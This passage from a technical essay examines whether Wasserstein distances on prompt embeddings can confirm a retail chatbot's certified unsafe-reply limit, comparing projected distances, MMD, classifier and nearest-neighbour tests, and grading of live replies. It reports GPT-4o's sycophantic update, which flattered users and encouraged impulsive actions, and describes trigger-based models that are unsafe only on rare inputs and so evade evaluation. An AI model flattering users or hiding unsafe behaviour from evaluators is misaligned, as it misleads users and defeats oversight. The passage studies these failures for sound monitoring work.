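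Most of the lopsided encoders are ordinary language models without special training for embeddings, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. An operator who monitors a chatbot's own hidden states is probably using vectors like these. An instruction can also make a specialized encoder's embeddings more lopsided. Tsukagoshi and Sasano measured how evenly embeddings fill the space on a scale from 0 to 1. gte-Qwen2 scored 0.006 with the clustering instruction that gave it its low dimension of 10.8, and 0.078 with the instruction for sentence similarity.

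### Hubs

High-dimensional data often contain hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Hubs arise because, when distances concentrate, a point slightly closer to the centre of the data than the rest is also slightly closer to almost every other point. Lopez Fune found that the imbalance in neighbour counts grew with the dimension in the simulations.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models, counting a point as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. When they compared passages by Euclidean distance, they found hubs in the neighbourhoods of passages with quite different meanings. They also compared the models' vectors for single tokens. For three of the five models, these distances reached down to zero, so they were not concentrated, but hubs still appeared. Many were junk tokens such as long runs of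 spaces.

Hubs affect W1 less than they affect a nearest-neighbour search. In two samples of equal size, the best pairing uses each message only once, so a hub cannot become the partner of hundreds of others. But the pairs are hard to interpret when many possible partners are almost equally far away, because a small change in the embeddings can reorder them, as Lopez Fune observed for nearest neighbours. The transport plan may therefore not show the retailer which kinds of question have replaced which, since paired messages may have little in common beyond being slightly closer than the alternatives.

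### Detecting a shift without measuring its size

The estimate can be far too high and still be very stable. The McDiarmid limit from the previous section holds in both directions, so for two samples of n independent messages,

P(the estimate differs from its mean by t or more) ≤ 2 · exp(−nt²/4).

With 2,000 messages in each sample, the estimate is within 0.086 of its mean at least 95% of the time, whatever the dimension. Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove a version of this bound that also covers unbounded data if extreme values are rare enough.

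More data reduces the random variation much faster than the upward bias. Increasing each sample from 2,000 to 200,000 messages lowers the 0.086 to 0.0086, but in 22 dimensions it lowers the chance level by only about a fifth, so the retailer would get almost the same inflated number every week.

A permutation test can use this stability because the shuffled distances are inflated too. Suppose that in the full embedding space, matched messages are on average 0.8 apart if they are about the same topic and 1.4 apart if one is routine and the other is about overheating. Two samples of launch traffic then give an estimate of about 0.80. In the hot summer, 15% of the messages have to be matched with one from the other topic, so the estimate is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 1.4 = 0.89. Shuffling gives both groups nearly the same share of overheating messages and brings the distance back to about 0.80. The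 shuffled distances would probably vary by less than 0.01, so the test would detect the shift with the lowest possible p-value.

The test would not measure the size of the shift. If the true distance between the topics is still 1.2, the true W1 is 0.18. The estimate of 0.89 is five times as large, and subtracting the chance level from it leaves 0.09, half the true value. Both ratios depend on the distances within and between topics, which the retailer cannot separate from the shift it wants to measure.

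High dimensions also weaken the test's guarantee. Maillard and Saumard prove that the test reliably detects shifts above a certain threshold. As the sample size n grows, this threshold shrinks like 1/√n in one dimension, but only like log n/√n in two and n^(−1/d) in d ≥ 3. If the data lie in a flat subspace, its dimension replaces d. A hundred times as much data therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of 10 in one dimension, 4.6 in three and only 1.2 in 22. The test can also detect shifts below the threshold, particularly if they move many messages into a previously almost empty region.

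### Why the budget is out of reach

The retailer would need an upper limit on W1 below 0.003 to confirm that traffic is still within the shift budget. The upper limit from the previous section is the estimate plus 0.077. Larger samples shrink the 0.077, but the estimate rarely falls much below the chance level.

As a rough illustration of the chance level, if the messages were spread evenly over a 22-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the average distance from a new message to the nearest of 2,000 reference messages would be more than 0.8, and the chance level would be at least that high. The upper limit on W1 would be about 0.88, and with L = 0.5 the bound would allow up to 45% of replies to be unsafe. Reducing the chance level to 0.003 would take more than 10⁵⁶ messages.

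Real messages cluster, so their chance level is probably lower. But even if it were only 0.1 for 2,000 messages and the intrinsic dimension were 10.8, the retailer would need more than 10¹⁹ messages in each sample to lower the chance level to 0.003, and no chatbot receives that many. The minimax bound also rules out a general-purpose estimator that avoids this problem, so the retailer cannot confirm its certification by measuring W1 on full embeddings.

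A permutation test that detects no shift cannot confirm that the shift is within the budget either, because with 2,000 messages the test usually misses a shift equal to the budget, even in the toy version.

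## Projections, regularised distances and other tests for text

The retailer cannot estimate W1 on full embeddings well enough to confirm its certification. It can estimate several related quantities much better, but most of them give only a lower bound on W1 or no bound.

### Averaging over many directions

The sliced Wasserstein distance between two samples of embeddings is the average, over all directions, of the W1 between their projections. Projecting an embedding x onto a direction θ, a vector of length one, gives the number θ·x, its position along that direction. Each sample becomes a list of numbers, and sorting the lists gives the W1 between them. Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, traces the idea to a 2011 paper in computer graphics.

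A projected distance never exceeds W1. The transport plan for the full embeddings pairs each x with some y, and |θ·x − θ·y| ≤ ‖x − y‖, just as the shadow of a stick under a vertical light is never longer than the stick. Pairing the projected points in the same way therefore costs at most W1, and the best pairing of the projected points costs no more than this one. The same is true for every direction, so

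sliced distance ≤ largest distance along any direction ≤ W1.

If the true projected distance is above the shift budget, W1 is too, and the retailer has reason to raise an alarm. But W1 may exceed the budget even when the projected distance is below it.

In high dimensions the sliced distance is usually tiny, because most directions are nearly perpendicular to the shift. Noroozi (2026), in *A Lower Bound on the Sliced Wasserstein Comparison Constant for Translated Measures*, calculates the ratio of the sliced distance to W1 when every point moves by the same vector. The ratio is 1/2 in three dimensions, and the formula gives about 0.029 for embeddings with 768 coordinates. In the toy version of the hot summer, the messages that change topic all move by the same vector, so in 768 dimensions the sliced distance would be 0.0052, compared with a W1 of 0.18.

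The retailer can correct for this by dividing the sliced distance by Noroozi's ratio, c, which gives a better lower limit on W1. The average of |θ·(x − y)| over all directions θ is c‖x − y‖, and repeating the proof with this average shows that the sliced distance is at most c · W1 for any two distributions. In the hot summer the corrected limit is exactly 0.18.

In practice, software averages over L random directions. *Leveraging Optimal Transport via Projections on Subspaces for Machine Learning Applications* (2023) gives the sorting time for n messages as L · n · log n, and the error from using only L directions as proportional to 1/√L. With 1,000 directions, this error is about 2.4% in the hot summer. The number of messages needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the dimension. If the embeddings were spread evenly over all directions, the chance level for 2,000 messages would be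 about 0.0015, well below 0.0052.

### Searching for the direction of the shift

The max-sliced distance uses only the direction with the largest W1. In the toy version this is the line through the two topics, along which they are still 1.2 apart, so the max-sliced distance equals the full W1 of 0.18. The k-dimensional projected distance is similar, but projects onto k perpendicular directions at once. By the same proof, it also never exceeds W1.

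The max-sliced distance is easy to estimate from samples but hard to compute. *Sharp bounds for max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (2024) describes an error bound that does not depend on the dimension for data inside a ball of fixed radius, such as embeddings of length one. However, *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2022) points out that the popular method for finding the direction that maximises the distance is not guaranteed to converge.

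A search over directions is also biased upwards, for the same reason as the plug-in estimate. To avoid this, the retailer can split its data, choose a direction (or any other function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1) on one half and compare the averages on the other half. The difference estimates a lower limit on W1. In the hot summer, the retailer could typically conclude from 1,000 fresh messages from each period, with 95% confidence, that W1 is at least 0.15, which is 50 times the budget. The method in the section on estimation gave only 0.039, even though it used all 2,000 messages.

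In Niles-Weed and Rigollet's spiked transport model, the projected distance equals W1. P and Q differ only within a k-dimensional subspace, and the part of each input outside the subspace has the same distribution under both and is independent of the part inside. We can therefore pair the inside parts optimally and give both members of each pair the same outside part. Each pair is then as far apart in the full space as in the subspace, so W1 is no larger than the projected distance.

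Under this model, when k is at least three, the error is the sum of a term that falls roughly like n^(−1/k), as it would in k dimensions, and a usually smaller term that depends on the full dimension. But Niles-Weed and Rigollet give evidence that no fast algorithm can achieve this error. They prove that any algorithm that uses the data only through averages of chosen functions needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with the dimension.

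The model is also a strong assumption for text. Customers with an overheating device may write longer or angrier messages than those asking about a bill, so the rest of the message may not be independent of the topic. If the parts outside the subspace do change, the projected distance can underestimate W1 by as much as the W1 distance between those parts. If the subspace has three of the 768 dimensions, the retailer would have to estimate that distance in the other 765, and would again face the problem of estimating W1 in high dimensions.

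### How little a small projected distance guarantees

For distributions in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, W1 is at most a constant times m^(2/(d+2)), where m is the max-sliced distance. *Nearly sharp comparison results for sliced and max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (Niles-Weed and Shkrob, 2026) proves that no larger exponent is possible. At d = 22 the exponent is 1/12, so if the constant were 1, m would have to be below 5 × 10⁻³¹ to guarantee a W1 of at most 0.003.

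Their proof builds on an example with many thin discs, tilted in different directions. The two distributions differ only across the thickness of each disc. A projection shows this difference clearly only if its direction is almost exactly perpendicular to the disc, so any single projection misses the difference in most of the discs, while W1 includes it for all of them.

Niles-Weed and Shkrob also prove a much better bound, that W1 is at most a constant multiple of the sliced distance. It applies if one distribution consists of separate points and the transport plan moves every input to the nearest of them. A change in the mix of existing topics violates this condition. In the hot summer, for example, the plan moves messages that already lie on the routine point to the overheating point.

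### Experiments with projected tests

In *Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance*, Wang, Gao and Xie (2020) combined the three-dimensional projected distance with a permutation test. They compared this test with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel-based distance explained below, on samples of 75 or 100 points from Gaussian distributions. The distributions differed either in the mean of one coordinate, in up to 120 dimensions, or in the variance of two coordinates, in up to 60 dimensions. The projected test had more power, especially in the higher dimensions.

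*Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (Hu and Lin, 2026) replaces the permutations with sample splitting. On half of the data, the method finds a projection that separates the two samples, then trains a neural network on the projected points so that its average output differs as much as possible between them. On the other half, it compares the network's average outputs for the two samples. If nothing has changed, the standardized difference follows a known distribution, so the test needs no permutations. Hu and Lin repeat this for projections onto 1, 5 and 10 dimensions and three degrees of sparsity, and combine the results.

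They measured power on simulated data with 250 points in each sample and a 5% false alarm rate. Each cell gives the power in 60 and then in 500 dimensions:

| What changed | Neural Wasserstein test | Projected test of 2020 | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 91% → 68% | 69% → 14% | 91% → 34% |
| Variances | 100% → 100% | 100% → 50% | 96% → 7% |
| Correlations only | 100% → 100% | 100% → 14% | 94% → 5% |

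For changes in the mean, MMD beat the projected test here, whereas Wang and colleagues found the opposite with smaller samples and a different shift, so which test is better depends on the details of the change. Hu and Lin's simulations also suit their method, which looks for sparse projections, because the changes in mean and variance are concentrated in the first few coordinates. A change of topic may well affect hundreds of an embedding's coordinates. Their one real dataset concerns DNA methylation in brain tumours, so how well the test works on text is an open question.

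### A safety score that carries the bound

One kind of projection does preserve the guarantee. Suppose a classifier gives each prompt x a score s(x), and the probability of an unsafe reply depends on the prompt only through this score, so that r(x) = h(s(x)) for some function h. If h changes by at most K per unit of score, the derivation of the original bound works for scores as well as for embeddings:

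R(Q) ≤ R(P) + K · W1(scores under P, scores under Q).

In the toy version, if the score equals the true risk, about 0.002 for routine prompts and 0.06 for overheating ones, then K is 1 and the shift budget is 0.0015. The hot summer moves 15% of the messages by 0.058, so W1 is 0.0087 and the unsafe rate is at most 0.85% + 0.87% = 1.72%. The true rate is about 1.4%, and the bound based on embeddings was 9.85%.

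The retailer can also estimate this distance well enough to use it. With 2,000 messages in each sample, the chance level in the toy version is about 0.0003, a fifth of the budget. If traffic has not changed, a 95% upper limit on W1 is typically about 0.001, so the retailer could usually confirm that it is within its budget. Real scores vary more. For scores between 0 and 1, the chance level with 2,000 messages could be as high as 0.016, but it falls as 1/√n.

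W1 is useful when the score is related to the risk but isn't exactly the probability of an unsafe reply, because the bound holds for every function h with a slope of at most K. If the score were exactly that probability, the average score would be the unsafe rate and the retailer wouldn't need W1.

The retailer can check the assumption with graded replies:

1. Group the replies by score and plot the unsafe rate in each group. The steepest part of the curve gives an estimate of K.
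2. Within each group, compare the unsafe rates for different topics, languages and message lengths. If the assumption holds, they differ only by chance.
3. Train a model to predict unsafe replies from both the score and the embedding. If it predicts better on held-out data than a model that uses only the score, the score misses part of the risk.
4. Grade some replies from the deployment window and see whether a given score still corresponds to the same unsafe rate.

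The original evaluation contains only 10 unsafe replies, which is too few for this. The retailer can grade replies to extra high-scoring prompts, since under the assumption the unsafe rate at a given score does not depend on how the prompts were chosen. It would need about 350 graded replies in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting that the unsafe rate in one group is 6% in English but 12% in Spanish.

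Passing these checks doesn't prove the assumption for kinds of prompts the retailer hasn't seen. Small errors also matter. If h(s(x)) differs from r(x) by δ on average under both P and Q, the bound rises by 2δ, so a δ of 0.075 percentage points uses up the whole budget.

### Sinkhorn divergence

The Sinkhorn divergence makes optimal transport easier to compute by blurring the plan. For a chosen ε > 0, let

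W_ε(P, Q) = min { E[d(x, y)] + ε · KL(γ ‖ P × Q) },

where γ ranges over all couplings. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of γ from random pairing, so a larger ε pushes the plan towards random pairing. Two samples of the same traffic would then have a large W_ε even with unlimited data, so the divergence subtracts each distribution's cost of transport to itself:

S_ε(P, Q) = W_ε(P, Q) − ½ W_ε(P, P) − ½ W_ε(Q, Q).

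The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of an n × n matrix until they have the right sums. Each pass takes about n² operations, compared with n³ for an exact solution. For a fixed ε, the estimation error falls as 1/√n, but the constant factor can grow exponentially with the dimension when ε is small.

In the hot summer, S_ε is close to 0.18 when ε is near zero but approaches 0.027 as ε grows, so the retailer cannot substitute it for W1 in the safety bound. The retailer could use the average distance travelled under the blurred plan, which is never less than the exact plug-in estimate, but this would add to an estimate that is already too high.

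### The Fréchet approximation

Another shortcut is to treat both samples as Gaussian. The 2-Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with means m_P and m_Q and covariance matrices Σ_P and Σ_Q has an exact formula:

F² = ‖m_P − m_Q‖² + tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Researchers call F the Fréchet distance. It requires no pairing of messages, and the matrix calculation for 768 coordinates takes a computer less than a second or so. But each covariance matrix has almost 300,000 separate entries, which 2,000 messages determine poorly, and F is zero for any change that preserves the means and covariances.

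F can also be larger than W1. In the hot summer, F is about 0.28 while W1 is 0.18, so a value of F above the budget does not prove that W1 is above it. The distance between the means is safer because it never exceeds W1. It is 0.18 in the hot summer. With 2,000 messages in each sample, each represented by a vector of length one, its chance level is at most about 0.03 in any dimension.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

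MMD compares how similar messages are within and between the samples. Similarity is measured by a kernel such as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how quickly it falls. With x and x′ drawn from P, and y and y′ from Q,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)].

For a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if P and Q are equal. Computing it takes about n² · d operations, and the estimation error is proportional to 1/√n in any dimension.

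MMD can get worse at detecting a shift as the number of dimensions grows, although its error bound, which doesn't depend on dimension, has led some researchers to expect otherwise. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows this with two Gaussians whose means stay 1 apart as dimensions are added. The Kullback–Leibler divergence stays at 0.5, so the data contain as much evidence of the shift as before. But with the usual bandwidth, the median distance between points, MMD² is only about 1/(e(d + 2)) in d dimensions, where e ≈ 2.72. It falls from 0.03 in 10 dimensions to 0.0004 in 1,000, while the bound on the error in estimating it stays the same.

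In their simulations, power fell as the dimension increased for every bandwidth they tried. They explain that some earlier experiments found little loss of power because those experiments shifted the mean in every coordinate, so the total shift grew with the dimension.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, work out which changes MMD can detect. If the sample size grows more slowly than √d, MMD detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. If it grows more slowly than d^(3/2), MMD mainly detects differences in means and covariances. For d = 768, √d is about 28 and d^(3/2) is about 21,000, so a retailer with 4,000 messages in total should expect MMD to miss changes that don't affect the means or covariances. This is only a rough guide, because the results concern growth rates and assume that the variance is spread over many directions, whereas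 in some embeddings a few directions dominate it.

### Classifiers and nearest neighbours

A classifier two-sample test trains a model on half of the data to tell reference messages from deployment messages, then measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, the accuracy should be about 50%. In the hot summer, the best possible rule is to label every overheating message "deployment" and every other message "reference", which is right 57.5% of the time. With 2,000 held-out messages, guessing would rarely exceed 52% accuracy.

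The retailer can then read the messages that the model most confidently labels "deployment" to see what is new. However, the model's accuracy does not measure how far messages have moved. An invisible character added to every deployment message could be enough to raise it to 100%. An accuracy of 50% may only mean that the model is too weak to find the difference.

Nearest-neighbour tests need no training. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools the two samples and counts how many of the reference points' nearest neighbours are also reference points. With 2,000 messages in each sample and one neighbour per message, the expected count without a shift is about 1,000. A much higher count means that reference messages tend to be closer to each other than to deployment messages. The older symmetric version (Norbert Henze, 1988) also counts deployment points whose nearest neighbours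 are deployment points.

Zakharov and colleagues compared these tests on samples of 250 points from Gaussian distributions with up to 2,500 dimensions. MMD and Hotelling's test, a classical comparison of means, were best at detecting a change in the mean. The asymmetric test was best at detecting an increase in variance, followed by MMD. The Sinkhorn divergence was much weaker in high dimensions, and the symmetric test lost almost all its power.

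Distance concentration can explain why the Sinkhorn divergence did badly. Suppose the standard deviation of every coordinate rises from 1 to 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, which gives a true W1 of about 3.2. Two reference points are typically 44.7 apart, two deployment points 49.2, and one of each 47.0. Shuffling the labels lets the transport plan match points from the same distribution, at an average distance of (44.7 + 49.2)/2, which is also about 47.0. A large shift therefore hardly changes the estimate relative to its chance level. Zakharov and colleagues used a small ε, so their divergence was close to the plug-in estimate and had the same problem.

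The same distances explain why the asymmetric test succeeded, but they also suggest a weakness. When the deployment points are more spread out, the nearest neighbour of almost every point is a reference point. This raises the asymmetric count, but the gain among reference points cancels the loss among deployment points in the symmetric count. If the deployment points were less spread out, the reference points' nearest neighbours would mostly be deployment points, and the asymmetric count would fall. The test raises an alarm only for high counts, so it would probably miss this change. Zakharov and colleagues tested only increases in variance.

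They also compared scientific abstracts written by people with abstracts generated by GPT-4, using multilingual-e5-large embeddings. Most of the tests separated the two reliably at moderate sample sizes. The formula for the asymmetric test's threshold gave the wrong rate of false alarms on these embeddings, but shuffling the labels corrected it. These results are encouraging for text, but this was an easy case because GPT-4 generated every abstract in the second sample, whereas only 15% of the messages change in the hot summer.

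### Which tool answers which question

| The retailer's question | Suitable tool | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Have the inputs changed at all? | MMD, a classifier or a nearest-neighbour test, with shuffled labels | Does not measure W1, and each test misses some kinds of change |
| What is new in the messages? | A classifier or the max-sliced direction, followed by reading the most extreme messages | Shows only differences that the method can find |
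| Is W1 above the budget? | A projection or other function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, chosen on separate data | Gives only a lower limit |
| Is W1 on full embeddings below the budget? | None of these | A small projected distance is compatible with a large W1 |
| Does the certified limit still hold? | W1 on a safety score | Harm must depend on the input only through the score |
| Is the unsafe rate now above the limit? | Grading replies to new prompts | Takes more work than comparing inputs |

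## Unsafe changes that leave the distance small

A small amount of new traffic can push the unsafe rate over the limit while barely changing W1. If outcomes change but the inputs do not, W1 does not change at all.

### A small share of dangerous traffic

Suppose a share ε of messages starts to come from a new source R, and the rest of the traffic stays the same. The new distribution is Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, so for any function φ,

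E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ] = ε · (E_R[φ] − E_P[φ]).

By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, W1(P, Q) is the largest value of the left side over all φ with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The factor ε does not depend on φ, so

W1(P, (1 − ε)P + εR) = ε · W1(P, R).

Suppose a website starts selling used batteries, and its customers ask the chatbot how to repair them. These messages make up 1.2% of traffic and are each at a distance of 1.2 from all other messages. Half of them get an unsafe reply, so the overall unsafe rate rises from 0.5% to 0.988 × 0.5% + 0.012 × 50% ≈ 1.1%, which is above the limit. By the dilution identity, W1 is the new messages' share of traffic times their distance from the rest, or 0.012 × 1.2 = 0.0144. This is less than a tenth of the 0.18 for the hot summer.

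The Lipschitz bound still holds, because 0.0144 is almost five times the shift budget of 0.003. But the retailer can hardly distinguish 0.0144 from chance. In the toy version, one in twenty pairs of samples from unchanged traffic is more than 0.016 apart, and a permutation test with 2,000 messages in each sample would detect the battery questions only about 40% of the time. With the matching distances assumed earlier for full embeddings, the estimate would rise only from 0.80 to about 0.807.

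Many other distances shrink in the same way. *Kernel Trace Distance* (2025) uses the same step for distances based on a norm, including MMD. MMD² shrinks even more, since a source that makes up 1.2% of the inputs has its contribution multiplied by 0.012², or 0.000144.

Counting the messages far from the reference set works better here than averaging distances. About 24 of the 2,000 messages in the window would be 1.2 away from everything in the reference set, which would not happen by chance in the toy version. If the retailer graded the replies to those 24, it would find about 12 unsafe ones, compared with an expected 0.12 at the old rate. If it instead graded 2,000 randomly chosen replies, it would find about 22 unsafe ones, which is within the inconclusive range of 13 to 28.

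The retailer can also sort messages into categories and look for new ones. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) does this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. The paper uses this distance instead of W1 because it reacts strongly to categories that occur in production but not in the evaluation set. With base-2 logarithms, a new category with 1.2% of traffic gives a distance of 0.078, while growth in an existing category from 5% to 6.2% gives 0.022.

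Identifying which categories have changed takes more data than detecting that something has changed. In a simulation where two of five categories changed, *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) identified exactly those two 61% of the time with 500 messages per sample and 98% of the time with 5,000.

### Rare but severe harms

The problem gets worse when the limit is very low. Suppose the retailer also certifies that at most 1 reply in 10,000 could cause a fire, and that the current rate is close to zero. A source that gets such replies half the time breaks this limit once it exceeds 0.02% of traffic. If the source lies at a distance of 1.2 from the certified traffic, W1 is then 0.00024. Two out of three windows of 2,000 messages would contain no messages from the source, so neither a distance nor a count would detect it in those windows.

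To catch such harms, the retailer has to screen all its traffic. It could run an inexpensive classifier on every reply and have people check whatever it flags. With 100,000 messages a day, the source would send about 20 of them and get about 10 dangerous replies, enough for people to notice if the classifier flags them.

### Changes in outcomes

W1 cannot detect pure conditional shift, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why no other input monitor can. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic computed from them, and the chance of an alarm remains equal to the false alarm rate. In that paper's tests of pure conditional shift, every monitored measure changed by exactly zero. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) similarly proves that, for models that rank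 shares, no combination of scores computed from the inputs can beat chance. A safety score computed from the prompt cannot detect this kind of shift either.

The right check for the chatbot depends on what has changed:

| What changes | Example | Measurement that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model behind the chatbot | Rerun the safety evaluation on the new version |
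| System prompt | An instruction to be brief makes the chatbot drop its warnings | Rerun the evaluation after every edit |
| Tool | The product database starts returning an outdated manual | Send a fixed set of prompts every day and grade the replies |
| Fact in the world | A manufacturer recalls a charger | Grade recent replies against current safety notices |

Comparing old and new replies would not reveal a recall, so the graders need to know about it.

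Rerunning an evaluation helps only if it covers the behaviour that changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

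Adding a single line to a system prompt can also make a model perform worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, added in April 2026, that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the line four days after release. The drop was in coding quality, but an instruction could weaken safety in the same way. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to this system prompt.

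Grading live traffic can reveal conditional shift, but small shifts take a long time to detect. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that sort user requests by intent and act only when they seem reliable enough. To simulate conditional shift, they turned a fraction of the correct, high-confidence answers into errors without changing the inputs. Their monitor labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 checkpoints, with a correction for repeated checks. A 2.5% shift adds at most two or three errors per 100 graded answers on average, and the monitor detected it within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases.

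Dilution affects graded replies as well as distances. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild loss of quality in one of six topics. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected it, even when a strong language model graded 30% of the replies, but separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same amount of grading. The retailer should therefore track the unsafe rate separately for overheating, billing and other topics. In simulations, the subgroup tests in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) had more power than MMD to detect changes that affected only some groups.

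If a language model does the grading, updating the grader can change the measured unsafe rate while the chatbot stays the same. To detect this, Li uses a fixed set of human-labeled "anchor" items, which the current grader rescores at regular intervals. Because the items and labels never change, only a change in the grader can systematically alter the gap between its scores and the labels. With 200 anchor items and one regrading for every five ordinary items, the method detected a real change of model version in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchor items and one regrading for every twenty ordinary items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

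### Contexts that are rare in the evaluation

A model can also be unsafe from the start, but only in a context that the evaluation seldom includes. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and sold to someone who lives where it snows constantly. The analysis compares a safe model with an unsafe one under these assumptions:

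- The models behave identically except on a set of "trigger" inputs, where their outputs have nothing in common.
- Triggers have a probability of at most p in the evaluation and at least q in deployment, where q is larger than p.
- The evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, and draws m independent inputs from the evaluation distribution.

Let G be the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs, with losses between 0 and 1. For any method of estimating the deployment risk, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

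(qG/4) · (1 − p)^m.

The factor (1 − p)^m comes from the chance that the evaluation contains no trigger. In that case the evaluator sees the same outputs from both models, even though their deployment risks differ by at least qG. Any single estimate is therefore wrong by at least qG/2 on average over the two models. This argument gives a bound twice as strong as Srivastava's.

Suppose that triggers make up 0.01% of the chatbot's evaluation distribution and 5% of its deployment distribution, and that they always get an unsafe reply instead of a safe one, so G = 1. With 2,000 test prompts, the expected error is at least 0.0125 × 0.82, or about 1 percentage point, which is as large as the retailer's entire limit.

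More common triggers are easier to find. For p = 0.001, Srivastava calculates that finding the first trigger takes 1,000 queries on average, and that 2,996 queries give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the original 2,000 prompts would contain only about two triggers, which would raise the number of unsafe replies from 10 to 12, and the chatbot would still pass. If triggers then made up 5% of deployment inputs, about 5.5% of replies would be unsafe.

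Whether W1 reveals the change depends on how far the triggers are from other messages. At a distance of 1.2, raising their share from 0.1% to 5% gives a W1 of 0.059, which a permutation test in the toy version would almost certainly detect. If the trigger is a phrase that moves the embedding by only 0.05, W1 is about 0.0025, which is within the budget of 0.003. But that budget is wrong because it assumes a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, and such a jump in risk over so short a distance requires a constant of about 20.

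Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not always help. Srivastava constructs triggers scattered so that every new query has the same probability p of hitting one, however the evaluator chooses it. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, every deployment input can be a trigger while no efficient evaluator can find one. Srivastava states that these worst-case constructions do not show that ordinary trained models behave this way.

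Grading replies from deployment avoids the problem because the triggers are common there. At an unsafe rate of 5.5%, a random sample of 2,000 replies would contain about 110 unsafe ones, more than the 29 needed to show the rate exceeds 1%. Srivastava also proposes a probe that reads the model's internal state to detect when a trigger is active. But even with a perfect probe, estimating the risk within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence under the proposal's guarantee requires almost a million samples each from evaluation and deployment. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,400 graded deployment replies are enough for the same accuracy.

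### Large shifts that do no harm

The opposite error is to treat a large distance as a sign of danger. Suppose 30% of the retailer's customers switch to Spanish, which the chatbot handles as well as English, and the encoder places the Spanish traffic at a W1 of 0.8 from the English. By the dilution identity, W1 is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. That is 80 times the budget and about 17 times the distance for the battery questions, but the unsafe rate is still 0.5%. Any W1 threshold low enough to catch the battery questions would also flag the switch to Spanish.

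A single odd message can have a similar effect if the representation has no upper limit. If one customer in a window of 2,000 pastes in a log file of 100,000 words, the W1 distance for message length rises by about 50 words. Scaling embeddings to length one prevents this.

Grading a sample of the Spanish replies would show that the shift is harmless. Without grading, the retailer can only look for indirect signs of deterioration. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor that uses such signs and is designed to ignore harmless shifts. The paper also proves that if a harmful shift does not raise the quantity the monitor tracks, the monitor must either miss many such shifts or raise many false alarms.

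Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, base the alarm on the risk itself and use a classifier to reduce the number of replies people must grade. Suppose the classifier labels 0.8% of 50,000 replies unsafe, and people grade 1,000 other replies and find that it overstates the rate by 0.2 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 0.6%. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the classifier is poor, although a poor classifier saves little grading. Because people grade some of the current replies, the method can also detect conditional shift.

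*WATCH* (2025) helps distinguish covariate shift from conditional shift by running one monitor on the inputs alone and another that also uses outcomes. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is a harmful covariate shift, and if only the second does, the cause is probably conditional shift.

Zhang and colleagues' alarm depends on the average risk since release, so a long safe period can hide a later increase. If the chatbot's unsafe rate were 0.5% for 90 days and then jumped to 1.5%, the average would take another 90 days to reach 1%. To notice the jump sooner, the retailer would also have to estimate the rate for recent weeks alone.

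## What experiments show about measured shift and safety

Even without a guarantee, W1 would be a useful warning if safety usually fell as the distance grew. Few experiments test this directly. The study with the best safety data doesn't compute a distance, and most studies that compute one measure accuracy or answer quality instead of safety.

### When a distance should rank harm correctly

The rise in the unsafe rate per unit of W1 varies widely among the chatbot's shifts:

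| Shift | W1 | Rise in unsafe rate (percentage points) | Rise per unit of W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about used batteries | 0.0144 | 0.59 | 41 |
| Hot summer | 0.18 | 0.87 | 4.8 |
| Questions about gift wrapping | 0.18 | −0.02 | −0.1 |
| Switch to Spanish | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

W1 correctly places the battery questions below the hot summer, but it ranks the harmless switch to Spanish as the worst of the four.

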